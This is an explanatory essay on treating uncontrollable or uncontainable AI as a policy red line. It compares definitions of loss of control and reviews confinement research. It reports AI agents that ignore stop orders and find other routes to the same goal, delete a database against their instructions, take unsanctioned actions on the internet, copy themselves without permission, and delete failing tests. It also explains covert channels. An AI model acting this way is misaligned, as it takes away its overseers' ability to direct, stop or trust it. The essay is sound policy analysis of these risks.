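# Uncontrollable or uncontainable AI as a red line for policy: what the category means and how it could be monitored

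## What do red line, control and containment mean?

An AI system is uncontrollable when nobody can reliably direct, correct or stop it, and uncontainable when the available means cannot keep it within a set boundary. Some governments, legislators and scientists want to treat such systems as a red line, a limit agreed in advance that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records that two international efforts to list where AI needs red lines, the Athens Roundtable and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, include loss of control alongside areas such as biological weapons and offensive hacking.

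Control is a term from engineering, containment from computer security, and red line from law and diplomacy. People often use one where they mean another. This confusion matters in practice because a company can contain an AI system within a boundary and still lack the control to stop it.

### From chatbots to agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as a paragraph of text. Developers train the program to adjust itself to fit a very large set of examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the product people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.

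An agent is an AI system that can act. Software around the model, called scaffolding, connects it to tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and keeps a memory of the work so far. The model proposes an action, and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. A person may type a goal in one sentence and come back hours later to find the work finished.

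A chatbot hardly needed a boundary, because its output affected the world through the person reading it. If a chatbot suggests a command that would wipe a disk, someone still has to copy and run it, whereas an agent runs the command itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says agents carry more risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

Brooker (2026) concludes on his engineering blog that an agent belongs in a "box", a strict layer of software that must sit outside the agent and fixes which tools it can call and what it can do with them. In his view, careful prompting and training help an agent succeed, but people build agents because they are flexible, and there is no guarantee how an agent will reach a goal if it is flexible enough to find its own way.

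Companies have meanwhile given agents more access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), by May 2026 the company routinely gave its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. Anthropic splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with what an agent can do and reach. A boundary limits the possible damage, so it is worth having even around an agent that rarely fails.

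### Alignment, control, containment and oversight

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on one of its servers. Each evening an engineer asks it to fix bugs in the company's billing program, and it works through the night. The company lets it run tests and read and change files in one folder, but blocks it from reaching anything beyond the server.

Alignment concerns what the agent is trying to do. The agent is aligned if it tries to produce working software, as the engineer intends, and misaligned in a small way if it deletes failing tests to make the results look clean. Control is the engineer's ability to direct, correct and stop the agent, for instance when she changes her mind. Containment means that the agent's actions stay within the folder and the server. Oversight means that people can see what the agent does soon enough to act on it, such as by reading a log of its commands.

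Definitions of "control" vary. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use it to cover monitoring and intervening together, and warn that their glossary defines terms only as they use them. Separating oversight from control is still useful, because a company may have a perfect log of an agent's actions and be unable to stop it.

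*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) argues that alignment (an agent wanting the right things) does not guarantee control (the agent stopping when told). Li, Feng and Sun tested this with 900 tasks, each of which gave an agent a risky objective, such as mapping a company's internal systems, together with a restriction or a signal to stop. The agent failed if it continued along the forbidden path. An agent running on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, failed in 63% of the tasks. Publicly available safety add-ons reduced the failure rate to 58%, and another add-on reduced it to 59%. The agent often acknowledged the restriction and then looked for another way to reach the same objective.

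The 63% figure can't be applied to everyday work, because Li and colleagues drew their tasks from methods for provoking bad behaviour. They also wrote the restrictions into the text the agent reads, so the experiment measured whether an agent obeys an instruction. It did not test whether an operator could have stopped the agent by force. The result does support the narrower claim that a model with safety training can treat an order to stop as one consideration among several.

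An AI system can be contained but not controlled, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the engineer types "stop" and the coding agent keeps rewriting the billing program until morning, but only within its own folder. The agent is contained, but the engineer doesn't control it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar real case, in which an AI system deleted an entire database although its instructions forbade it to modify the code. The system had the access it needed to delete the database, and the instruction was the only safeguard.

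When the boundary is looser, the same failure can affect people outside the test. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and there was a campaign to persuade a maintainer of such a project to give approval. None of this required an escape, because the test environment worked as its builders intended, so containment in this technical sense protects outsiders only as well as the boundary people choose.

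Suppose instead that a technician leaves a gap in the company's firewall. The coding agent, looking for a missing software library, goes out through the gap and downloads one from an unknown website. The engineer notices this in the log and tells the agent to stop, and it does. She then closes the gap and checks the download. This is a containment failure, but the agent remained under control because it stopped when told to. If it had copied itself to machines she cannot reach, the containment failure could have become a loss of control. Definitions of that term differ on how severe and lasting the situation must be.

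She could step in only because she had read the log. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies tightened their boundaries after agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, but the ability to detect a loss of control fell behind. Verma also argues that people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see. That claim is a little too strong for containment, since a firewall blocks traffic whether or not anyone is watching, but people cannot repair a gap in it until they know about it.

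### What a system can do, tends to do and may do

Whether the coding agent leaves its server depends partly on the model and partly on what the company has given it access to. Stix and colleagues, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, offer terms for both. A capability is something a system can do under ideal conditions, with enough resources and skilled people drawing out its best performance. A propensity is what it tends to do in real use. For example, the coding agent may be capable of finding holes in a firewall but never look for them.

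Affordances are the tools and access through which a system can affect the world, and permissions are what it has authority to do with them. Without an email account, for example, an agent lacks the affordance to send email. An agent that can open a social media site to read posts may not have permission to publish any. In the British tests, the agents' access to the open internet allowed far more than they had permission to do, and no technical barrier blocked the uses that weren't permitted. Security specialists try to keep this gap small through the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access and authority its task requires.

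For policy, these terms differ in who can act on them and how soon. A company can withdraw an agent's internet access within hours. Changing what a model can do or tends to do requires training, and researchers do not agree on which capabilities, at which level, would be enough for a loss of control. Stix and colleagues therefore base their practical advice on affordances, permissions and the setting in which a system works. They concede that every restriction also makes the system less useful, so commercial pressure works against restrictions. Anthropic's change of mind about Claude's access from one year to the next is an example of that pressure.

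Whether an AI is uncontrollable therefore usually depends on what it can access as well as on the model itself. A model that is easy to stop inside a chat window may be very hard to stop once it has passwords for rented computers in several countries.

### Red lines, thresholds and ordinary risk limits

Most safety rules involve trade-offs. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A regulator may set one level above which risk is unacceptable and a lower level below which no further action is required. Between the two, many industries keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a company adds safeguards until the cost of adding more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The limit on tolerable risk therefore depends on costs and benefits.

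A red line is a fixed limit that forbids an act whatever the act would achieve. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The ban on chemical weapons, for example, applies even when a commander would find them useful.

A threshold is a stated, checkable level of capability, behaviour or risk that requires a set response. Several AI companies have written thresholds into their safety policies. Anthropic, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines a capability threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability" that signals a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. One such level was the ability to do, without human help, the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Reaching a threshold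 does not break a rule, but it obliges the company to apply the stronger safeguards.

Experts want different consequences in the two cases. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with a series of statements from −2 to 2. The survey defined a red line as a level of capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place, but noted that no definition is universally accepted.

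| If a system exceeds ... | Response | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| a capability threshold | add safeguards | 1.23 |
| a capability threshold, and adequate safeguards are impossible | pause development and deployment | 0.83 |
| a red line | pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
| a risk threshold | follow a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, and respondents answered before the incidents of 2026. Still, the answers fit the concepts. Respondents backed an unconditional pause for red lines but were evenly split on any automatic rule for estimated risk, mainly because they distrusted the estimates.

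Thresholds can also keep a developer from reaching a red line. Suppose a red line prohibits agents from copying themselves to machines outside their operators' reach. The software company could set its threshold well before that point, at the agent completing some of the necessary steps in a test. If the agent did so, the company would cut the agent's network access, bring in outside testers and stop further training until they were satisfied. The gap between the threshold and the red line has to be wide enough to allow for errors in the test and any growth in the agent's abilities before the next test. Casper and colleagues describe thresholds as early warnings or as red lines in their own right.

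Early warning matters more here than for most limits, because people who have lost control of an AI system may, by definition, have lost the means to respond, whereas a speeding driver can still brake.

### What makes a good red line

In March 2025 a group of AI specialists that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell set out, in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, three properties that an effective red line would ideally have:

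- Clarity: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation is a severe harm and plainly offends against what society accepts.
- Universality: the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

The group then admitted that some of its candidates fall short. A ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction lacks clarity, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. A ban on defamation lacks universality, because defamation law differs between countries.

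Uncontrollable AI does well on obvious unacceptability, since few people anywhere would defend a system that nobody can stop. It does less well on clarity. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. For example, a rule that no agent may copy itself to another machine is fairly easy to check, but it would also prohibit a harmless backup and would not cover an agent that stays in place and persuades its operators not to switch it off. Another participant, who had worked at a leading AI company, saw some merit in this crudeness and called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

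### Lines on uses and lines on behaviour

The World Economic Forum article also distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviour by AI. Red lines on use restrict people. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) lists several from the European Union's AI Act, including bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It compares these bans to ordinary product safety law, under which an American regulator banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths. Red lines on behaviour restrict what the system does, even when a person with a legitimate purpose has asked for it. For example, an agent must not spy through a webcam, even if the footage would help its user.

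Limits on human conduct and limits on AI behaviour call for different enforcement. Penalties after the event are the usual way to enforce limits on conduct. For behaviour, the World Economic Forum group would add requirements before release, such as certification or a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe. Uncontrollable AI belongs in the behaviour category, since a system can slip out of control without anyone misusing it. Randolph and Rotenberg recall an early attempt at a rule for that case, a "termination obligation" in guidelines they had helped to promote. It requires that a system no longer under human control be shut down, so it is useful only while someone is still able to do that.

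Partly for this reason, much of the international debate has moved from behaviour to capability, and towards having developers show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous ability, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* observes. Capability lines and behaviour lines are easily mixed. In a list of red lines agreed in 2024 and reprinted by Schuett and colleagues, Western and Chinese scientists said that no AI system should "be able to" copy itself without human approval, but that none should "take actions" to increase its power unduly. The company with the coding agent would cross a capability line when a test showed that the agent could copy itself, even if nothing had yet gone wrong on the server, and a behaviour line when the agent actually did so.

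## When does an AI system count as uncontrollable?

A red line against uncontrollable AI has to define what it forbids. Most people who have tried to write a definition describe "loss of control", but the field has no settled meaning for that term, as Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Stix and colleagues reached the same conclusion after comparing texts by legislators, research institutes and scientists. The widest of these texts would count an AI system editing the wrong file as a loss of control, while the narrowest counts only cases where every human attempt to contain the system has failed.

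### What the main definitions require

Definitions of "loss of control" differ most on whether people must be unable to get control back. Other industries don't require this. In aviation, Stix and colleagues found, the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, even if the pilot recovers a moment later. The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, was much stricter, requiring AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps that condition.

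The *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed the definition of loss of control so that regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether cases where recovery is possible but very difficult would count. The new wording clearly includes them.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has no such condition. It covers the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which would include a temporary loss. It lists possible sources of this risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

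Definitions also differ on severity. In July 2025 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Shanghai. Its definition, quoted by Stix and colleagues, describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "posing catastrophic and existential risks". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the signatories. The signatories warned that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures. The declaration from the group's next meeting, in London in 2026, still placed loss of control among the challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

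RAND, an American research institute, used similar terms in a 2025 report on emergency preparedness. Its definition requires that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" results. A near miss can qualify because the results need only be potentially catastrophic.

The *Gladstone Action Plan*, which the American firm Gladstone AI published in 2024, defines loss of control by the system's own ability. It happens when a future AI becomes "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

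Two American senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, went furthest in the other direction. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill they introduced in the U.S. Senate that September, lists seven tests for a "loss-of-control scenario". An AI system needs to meet only one of them:

- It acts against its instructions or programming.
- It departs from rules that its designers or operators have set.
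- It changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorisation.
- It goes beyond the scope people intended for it.
- It pursues goals other than the intended ones.
- It undermines the means of overseeing it or shutting it down.
- It otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Only the last test mentions harm, and none of them requires an advanced system. The bill's definition of an AI system covers any model, program or tool in the field of AI.

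Most of these texts use control as the criterion, while RAND's uses oversight. If an agent works unseen for a month, people lack oversight of it, but they still control it if it stops as soon as anyone asks.

Whether a system counts as uncontrollable also depends on whose control is meant. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* and the Shanghai statement refer to "anyone's" control. If a thief steals a model and runs it, the theft alone would not meet these definitions, because the thief can still stop that copy even though the developer no longer can. The EU wording is less clear, since "humans" could mean the developer or people in general.

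| Definition | Must control be unrecoverable? | How severe must the harm be? | How capable must the system be? | Control or oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Yes, or nearly ("no clear path") | Not stated | General-purpose; no level given | Control |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Extremely costly to regain, or impossible | Not stated, though the cost of recovery implies a serious event | General-purpose; the accompanying text expects advanced abilities | Control |
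| Shanghai statement, 2025 | Not stated | Must pose catastrophic and existential risks | General-purpose; no level given | Control |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | No | None in the definition itself | No level given | Control |
| RAND report, 2025 | No | Potentially catastrophic | Autonomous and general-purpose | Oversight |
| *Gladstone Action Plan*, 2024 | Yes, in effect | Not stated | Able to defeat all human efforts | Control, in the form of containment |
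| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | No | None for six of the seven tests | Any AI system | Both |

### A copy that runs for three days

Suppose the software company's coding agent runs on a model stored on the company's own server. On Friday evening, without being asked, the agent uses the company's cloud account to rent a server elsewhere. It copies the model and the scaffolding there and starts a second agent, which continues fixing bugs. On Monday evening the engineer notices an unfamiliar $400 charge and calls the hosting company, which shuts down the rented server and wipes it.

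This is a loss-of-control scenario under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill because the agent went beyond its intended scope. Even if the copying had failed, the attempt would have counted as an "adverse AI incident", the bill's broader category for events the government should study.

The EU Code is harder to apply. The engineer could have had the copy switched off at any time, but for three days she didn't know it existed. On a literal reading the case fits, because humans can't "reliably" shut down a copy if they find it only when somebody happens to read an invoice. Stix and colleagues argue against reading the Code so literally, because it classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A stray bug-fixer has no such impact. Their reading seems right for the weekend itself. However, the Code defines a risk rather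 than an event, and the fact that a model has copied itself once is evidence about what it might do on a larger scale.

Oversight failed and the result was unintended, but the RAND and Shanghai definitions also require the incident to be potentially catastrophic. The weekend would not qualify if the model could do little beyond repairing billing software. It might qualify if the model could also break into a power company's network, even though the copy never tried. Anyone applying these definitions would need to know the model's capabilities as well as its actions.

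Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* would exclude the case, as would the *Singapore Consensus* and the *Gladstone Action Plan*. A telephone call was a clear and easy way to regain control, and the first human attempt to contain the copy worked.

Now suppose the copy had spread to thousands of machines over the weekend, and removing it meant taking hospital and port systems offline for weeks. This would meet the 2026 edition's wording, because regaining control was extremely costly, and arguably the 2025 wording too. It still wouldn't meet Gladstone's, because people eventually contained the system.

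Nobody could have told these two cases apart on Saturday afternoon. Whether control can be recovered depends partly on what happens later, and people find out by trying. A definition that depends on recovery can therefore classify an event afterwards, but it gives officials little help during the event.

### Sorting losses of control by severity and persistence

Definitions of loss of control conflict, so Stix and colleagues looked at what researchers describe when they write about it. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and collected passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome. Forty scenarios met at least one of four definitions, including the EU Code's and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's. Only 12 of those described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost.

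Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involved engineered pandemics, two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each involved war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation.

Stix and colleagues placed each scenario on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing more and halting the damage it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones up again. They then divided the graph into three bands:

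- Deviation: the event causes limited harm or inconvenience, and people can stop it at little or no cost.
- Bounded loss of control: the event causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: the harm is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the Bounded band and four in the Strict band. In one of the eight, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

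Stix and colleagues set the boundary between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion in economic losses. They based the figure on a 2011 exercise, led by the US Department of Homeland Security, to identify which incidents would count as national-level events. A cyberattack on data qualified if it caused at least $1 billion in economic losses, which they adjusted for inflation. They treat anything below the threshold as a Deviation, not a loss of control. The three-day copy, which cost $400 and some staff time, falls far below it. So does a case they cite in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

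They scored each scenario from its estimated cost with this formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The $400 copy would score 18, the cut-off is 62, and extinction, priced at about $550 trillion, scores 100.

The bands are useful for separating a nuisance from a disaster, but the evidence for their exact boundaries is thin. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios cost about $30 billion, roughly 20 times the cut-off, so the scenarios would have fallen into the same bands with a cut-off of $5 billion or $20 billion. The same American exercise also used a lower figure, $100 million, for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues chose the highest figure available, and they do not describe any of their boundaries as exact.

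They also infer from the absence of small scenarios that "loss of control" does not refer to small events. This inference has some support, because the Hawley-Blumenthal definition was among their filters and would have let small events through. But they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that subject have little reason to describe small events in detail. Most of the works they reviewed also did not use the term "loss of control".

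A deeper problem is that Stix and colleagues use cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence. They could not estimate persistence separately, so they gave each scenario the same score on both axes, and the graph in effect has one dimension. This hides the cases most relevant to whether a system is "uncontrollable". A program that copies itself around the internet for years, and that nobody manages to remove, but which does almost nothing, would be highly persistent and barely severe. Its low cost would make it a Deviation. A trading system that loses $5 billion in an hour before someone unplugs it would land in the more serious Bounded band, even though people were able to stop it.

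Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be the best measure and suggest effects on health or wellbeing as alternatives. About half of their estimates are their own rough calculations. They also caution that extinction may be over-represented among the 12 because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

### One threshold or many degrees

A red line is easiest to justify if loss of control happens at a single threshold, with recovery always possible before it and never after. The Gladstone definition fits this picture, as do the definitions of researchers who, according to Stix and colleagues, expect loss of control once AI becomes more intelligent than humans or reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability. Stuart Russell, whose writing on the control problem shaped much of this debate, refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". The phrase implies that some level of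 capability is enough, without specifying that level or implying that control would be lost all at once.

Gruetzemacher makes the threshold view more precise by splitting the 2026 wording of the *International AI Safety Report* into two cases. If regaining control is extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the system and removing the threat. If it is impossible, no response plan can help, so the only useful work is prevention. He separates the two cases by whether the system has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

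However, Gruetzemacher argues that people can raise this threshold. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that only humans can operate, and autonomous machines could require cryptographic authorisation built into their hardware. Enough of these defences would make it possible, though very expensive, to stop a system that would otherwise be unstoppable. If he is right, the threshold depends on how well prepared the rest of the world is as well as on the AI's capability.

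Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reject the idea of a single crossing. They complain that most writers on loss of control never say what control is, and they define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account, this takes four things:

- People can set goals and change them.
- They have a working control loop, meaning that they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
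- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the theory of control systems calls requisite variety.
- The parts of the system pursue goals that are sufficiently aligned with one another and with the overall goal.

Each of these can fail separately and to a different degree. Over the three-day weekend, the engineer's control loop failed at the sensing stage because she did not know about the copy, though she could still have intervened. If the copy had been renting new servers faster than she could close the accounts, she would have lacked requisite variety instead.

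Chin and colleagues also treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level. The engineer lost control of one copy of one program while the company kept control of its business. They conclude that losses of control already happen and happened long before AI. Their framework is therefore good for diagnosing what went wrong but too broad to serve as a red line, since no law could prohibit every failure to achieve a goal. A legislator who used it would still have to specify whose control counts and over what.

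Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case for the threshold view. Kulveit and colleagues proposed the idea in 2025. Chin and colleagues summarise it as a slow loss of control over civilisation through many small disruptions by AI. The incentives acting on the economy, culture and the state could make each drift away from human preferences, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

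A city could lose control of an AI system even if the system follows every instruction. Suppose the city uses it to draft decisions on housing benefit. The drafts are good, so officials start approving them without reading them closely. The city stops replacing caseworkers who retire, and other departments adapt their software to the system. Fifteen years later the council wants to change course, but nobody remembers how to do the work by hand, and switching the system off would leave thousands of people without money for rent. Nobody could have identified the day the city lost control, because it happened gradually.

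*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from 14 interviews with specialists in AI, cybersecurity and intelligence work. As agents prove useful, their operators check the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give. These are expert judgements, not measurements of how fast oversight declines, but the process they describe requires only technical abilities that AI systems already have.

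The definitions differ on whether to include this slow process. The *Singapore Consensus* includes "passively ceding control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it passive loss of control and limits its analysis to AI systems that actively undermine control. Stix and colleagues leave it out because its outcomes are too uncertain to quantify, though they concede that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose starting point is hard to identify. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is broad, but it would not cover the housing system, which obeyed its instructions and stayed within its intended scope.

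Gruetzemacher includes gradual disempowerment as a form of accidental loss of control. For accidents, he proposes a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off like the ones that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. This suits AI agents that interact too quickly for people to follow, since disconnecting them from each other ends the problem. It is a poor fit for the housing system because no sudden event would trip the breaker, and the city could no longer cope with a sudden shutdown.

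The law often sets a sharp threshold within a gradual change, such as the age of adulthood, so a red line is still possible even if people lose control gradually. But age is easy to measure, while human disempowerment has no agreed scale. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing ways to estimate it. Until such methods exist, it will be much easier to apply a red line to a particular system that people cannot stop than to a society that has slowly become unable to do without its AI systems.

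### What a poor definition costs a regulator

If a definition is too broad, serious events are hard to pick out from trivial ones. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would set up a testing programme in the US Department of Energy to collect data on how likely each advanced AI system is to cause adverse incidents. Its definition of loss of control covers any AI system, but only developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part. A developer that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

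Almost any system would eventually have a loss-of-control scenario, because departing from an operator's rules is enough to qualify. Congress would learn little about which systems are dangerous from a count that gives a wrongly edited file the same weight as a runaway copy. The broad definition would do limited damage in this bill, which requires developers to take part in testing but does not ban systems that do badly. It would do much more if a later law used the same words to trigger a compulsory pause, which could then apply to every advanced system at once. Such a law is a realistic concern because, under the bill, the Secretary of Energy would recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, based on the programme's findings. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced as the latest action.

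Stix and colleagues worry that a broad definition could lead to "crying wolf". If officials announce a loss of control each time an agent ignores an instruction, the public may see the danger as exaggerated and pay less attention to a serious warning. A broad definition could also discourage developers from testing for problems, since even a system's failed attempt to escape control, found in a private test, would count against them.

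If a definition is too narrow, the regulator can't do anything when it is met, because a shutdown order has no effect once control can't be regained. Cost thresholds have a similar weakness, because nobody can add up $1.4 billion in damage until most of it has happened. A narrow definition also excludes near misses. The three-day copy did little harm, but a regulator would learn from it that the model can replicate itself, that it will do so without instructions, and that the company took three days to notice. Stix and colleagues exclude such events from loss of control but accept that some may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse.

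A regulator can avoid part of this trade-off by using different definitions for different consequences. A duty to report incidents can use a broad definition, because an unnecessary report takes only a few hours of work. A ban or a compulsory pause needs a narrower one, because stopping a system by mistake may do its developer and users serious harm. But the narrower definition has to describe something officials can observe while they still have time to act, such as a system copying itself without permission or disabling its off switch, and "impossible to regain control" does not.

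## Can a capable AI system be contained at all?

Computer scientists worked on containment long before AI agents existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, for example to calculate tax from a list of salaries. The customer needs the result but doesn't want the salaries passed on to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

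The program could leak the salaries in obvious ways, such as saving them in a file for its owner or sending the owner a message. If the owner receives a copy of the bill, the program can also encode information in the amount it charges. It can also alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, so that another program can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information.

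The simplest remedy is total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejected this as "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. He would instead let the program call other programs that the customer trusts or has also confined. The operating system would then have to disguise the program's effect on the machine, for instance by slowing the program down or making pointless disk requests. This could be inefficient, so a customer who could tolerate a small leak might limit its size instead. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel that could leak data in even a moderately complex system.

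Steven Lipner reached a similar view in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing the ordinary channels has little effect on a computer's efficiency, but closing the covert ones seems to bring an "unreasonable performance penalty".

Lampson meant his confinement rules to hold for any program, so they did not depend on predicting what a program would do. He accepted that some programs would stop working under them.

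### Boxes and oracles

An intelligent system might talk its user into removing the restrictions, which a tax program can't do even if it can leak salaries. Later writers therefore had to treat the people around the computer as a possible means of escape. They often called containment "boxing". *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), which gives advice on building secure test environments, uses boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms.

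One proposal was to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control one and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that most oracles would have an incentive to manipulate their users to gain more control, and they looked for designs without that incentive.

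Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, suggested in 2012 that an oracle could be restricted to yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, which leaves little room for persuasion or for useful work. An engineer could ask the oracle whether a particular line of her billing program contains a bug, but she would have to find the line and write the correction herself.

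Yampolskiy returned to the problem with James Babcock and János Kramár in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Under their definition, a contained system must not tamper with its environment without authorisation or corrupt what its testers observe. They thought existing proposals were too burdensome for competing projects, and argued that lighter measures could still reduce the risk.

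These proposals all involve a trade-off between isolation and usefulness. A computer with no connections, locked in a room nobody enters, would contain almost any AI system, but the system would be useless. Each channel that makes a system useful, such as a web connection or a person who reads its output, could also allow it to do harm.

### The argument from the halting problem

An ideal container would avoid the trade-off by blocking only harmful actions. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no such container can exist for a superintelligence. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and "allows it otherwise".

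The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program with a given input will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will finish, then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the containment problem to this one:

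1. Assume that someone has written Harm, a program that always finishes and correctly determines whether any program, given any input, will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T finishes.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, then does something that harms people.
4. Running T in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T finishes.
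5. Run Harm on HaltHarm. If the result is "harmful", T finishes. If the result is "harmless", T runs forever.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof so far is about programs in general. To apply it to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input, the state of the world, could be arbitrarily complex. A container that had to predict the superintelligence's behaviour perfectly would then need something like Harm.

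The same reasoning applies to many properties besides harm. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue about whether anyone could verify that an AGI is aligned.

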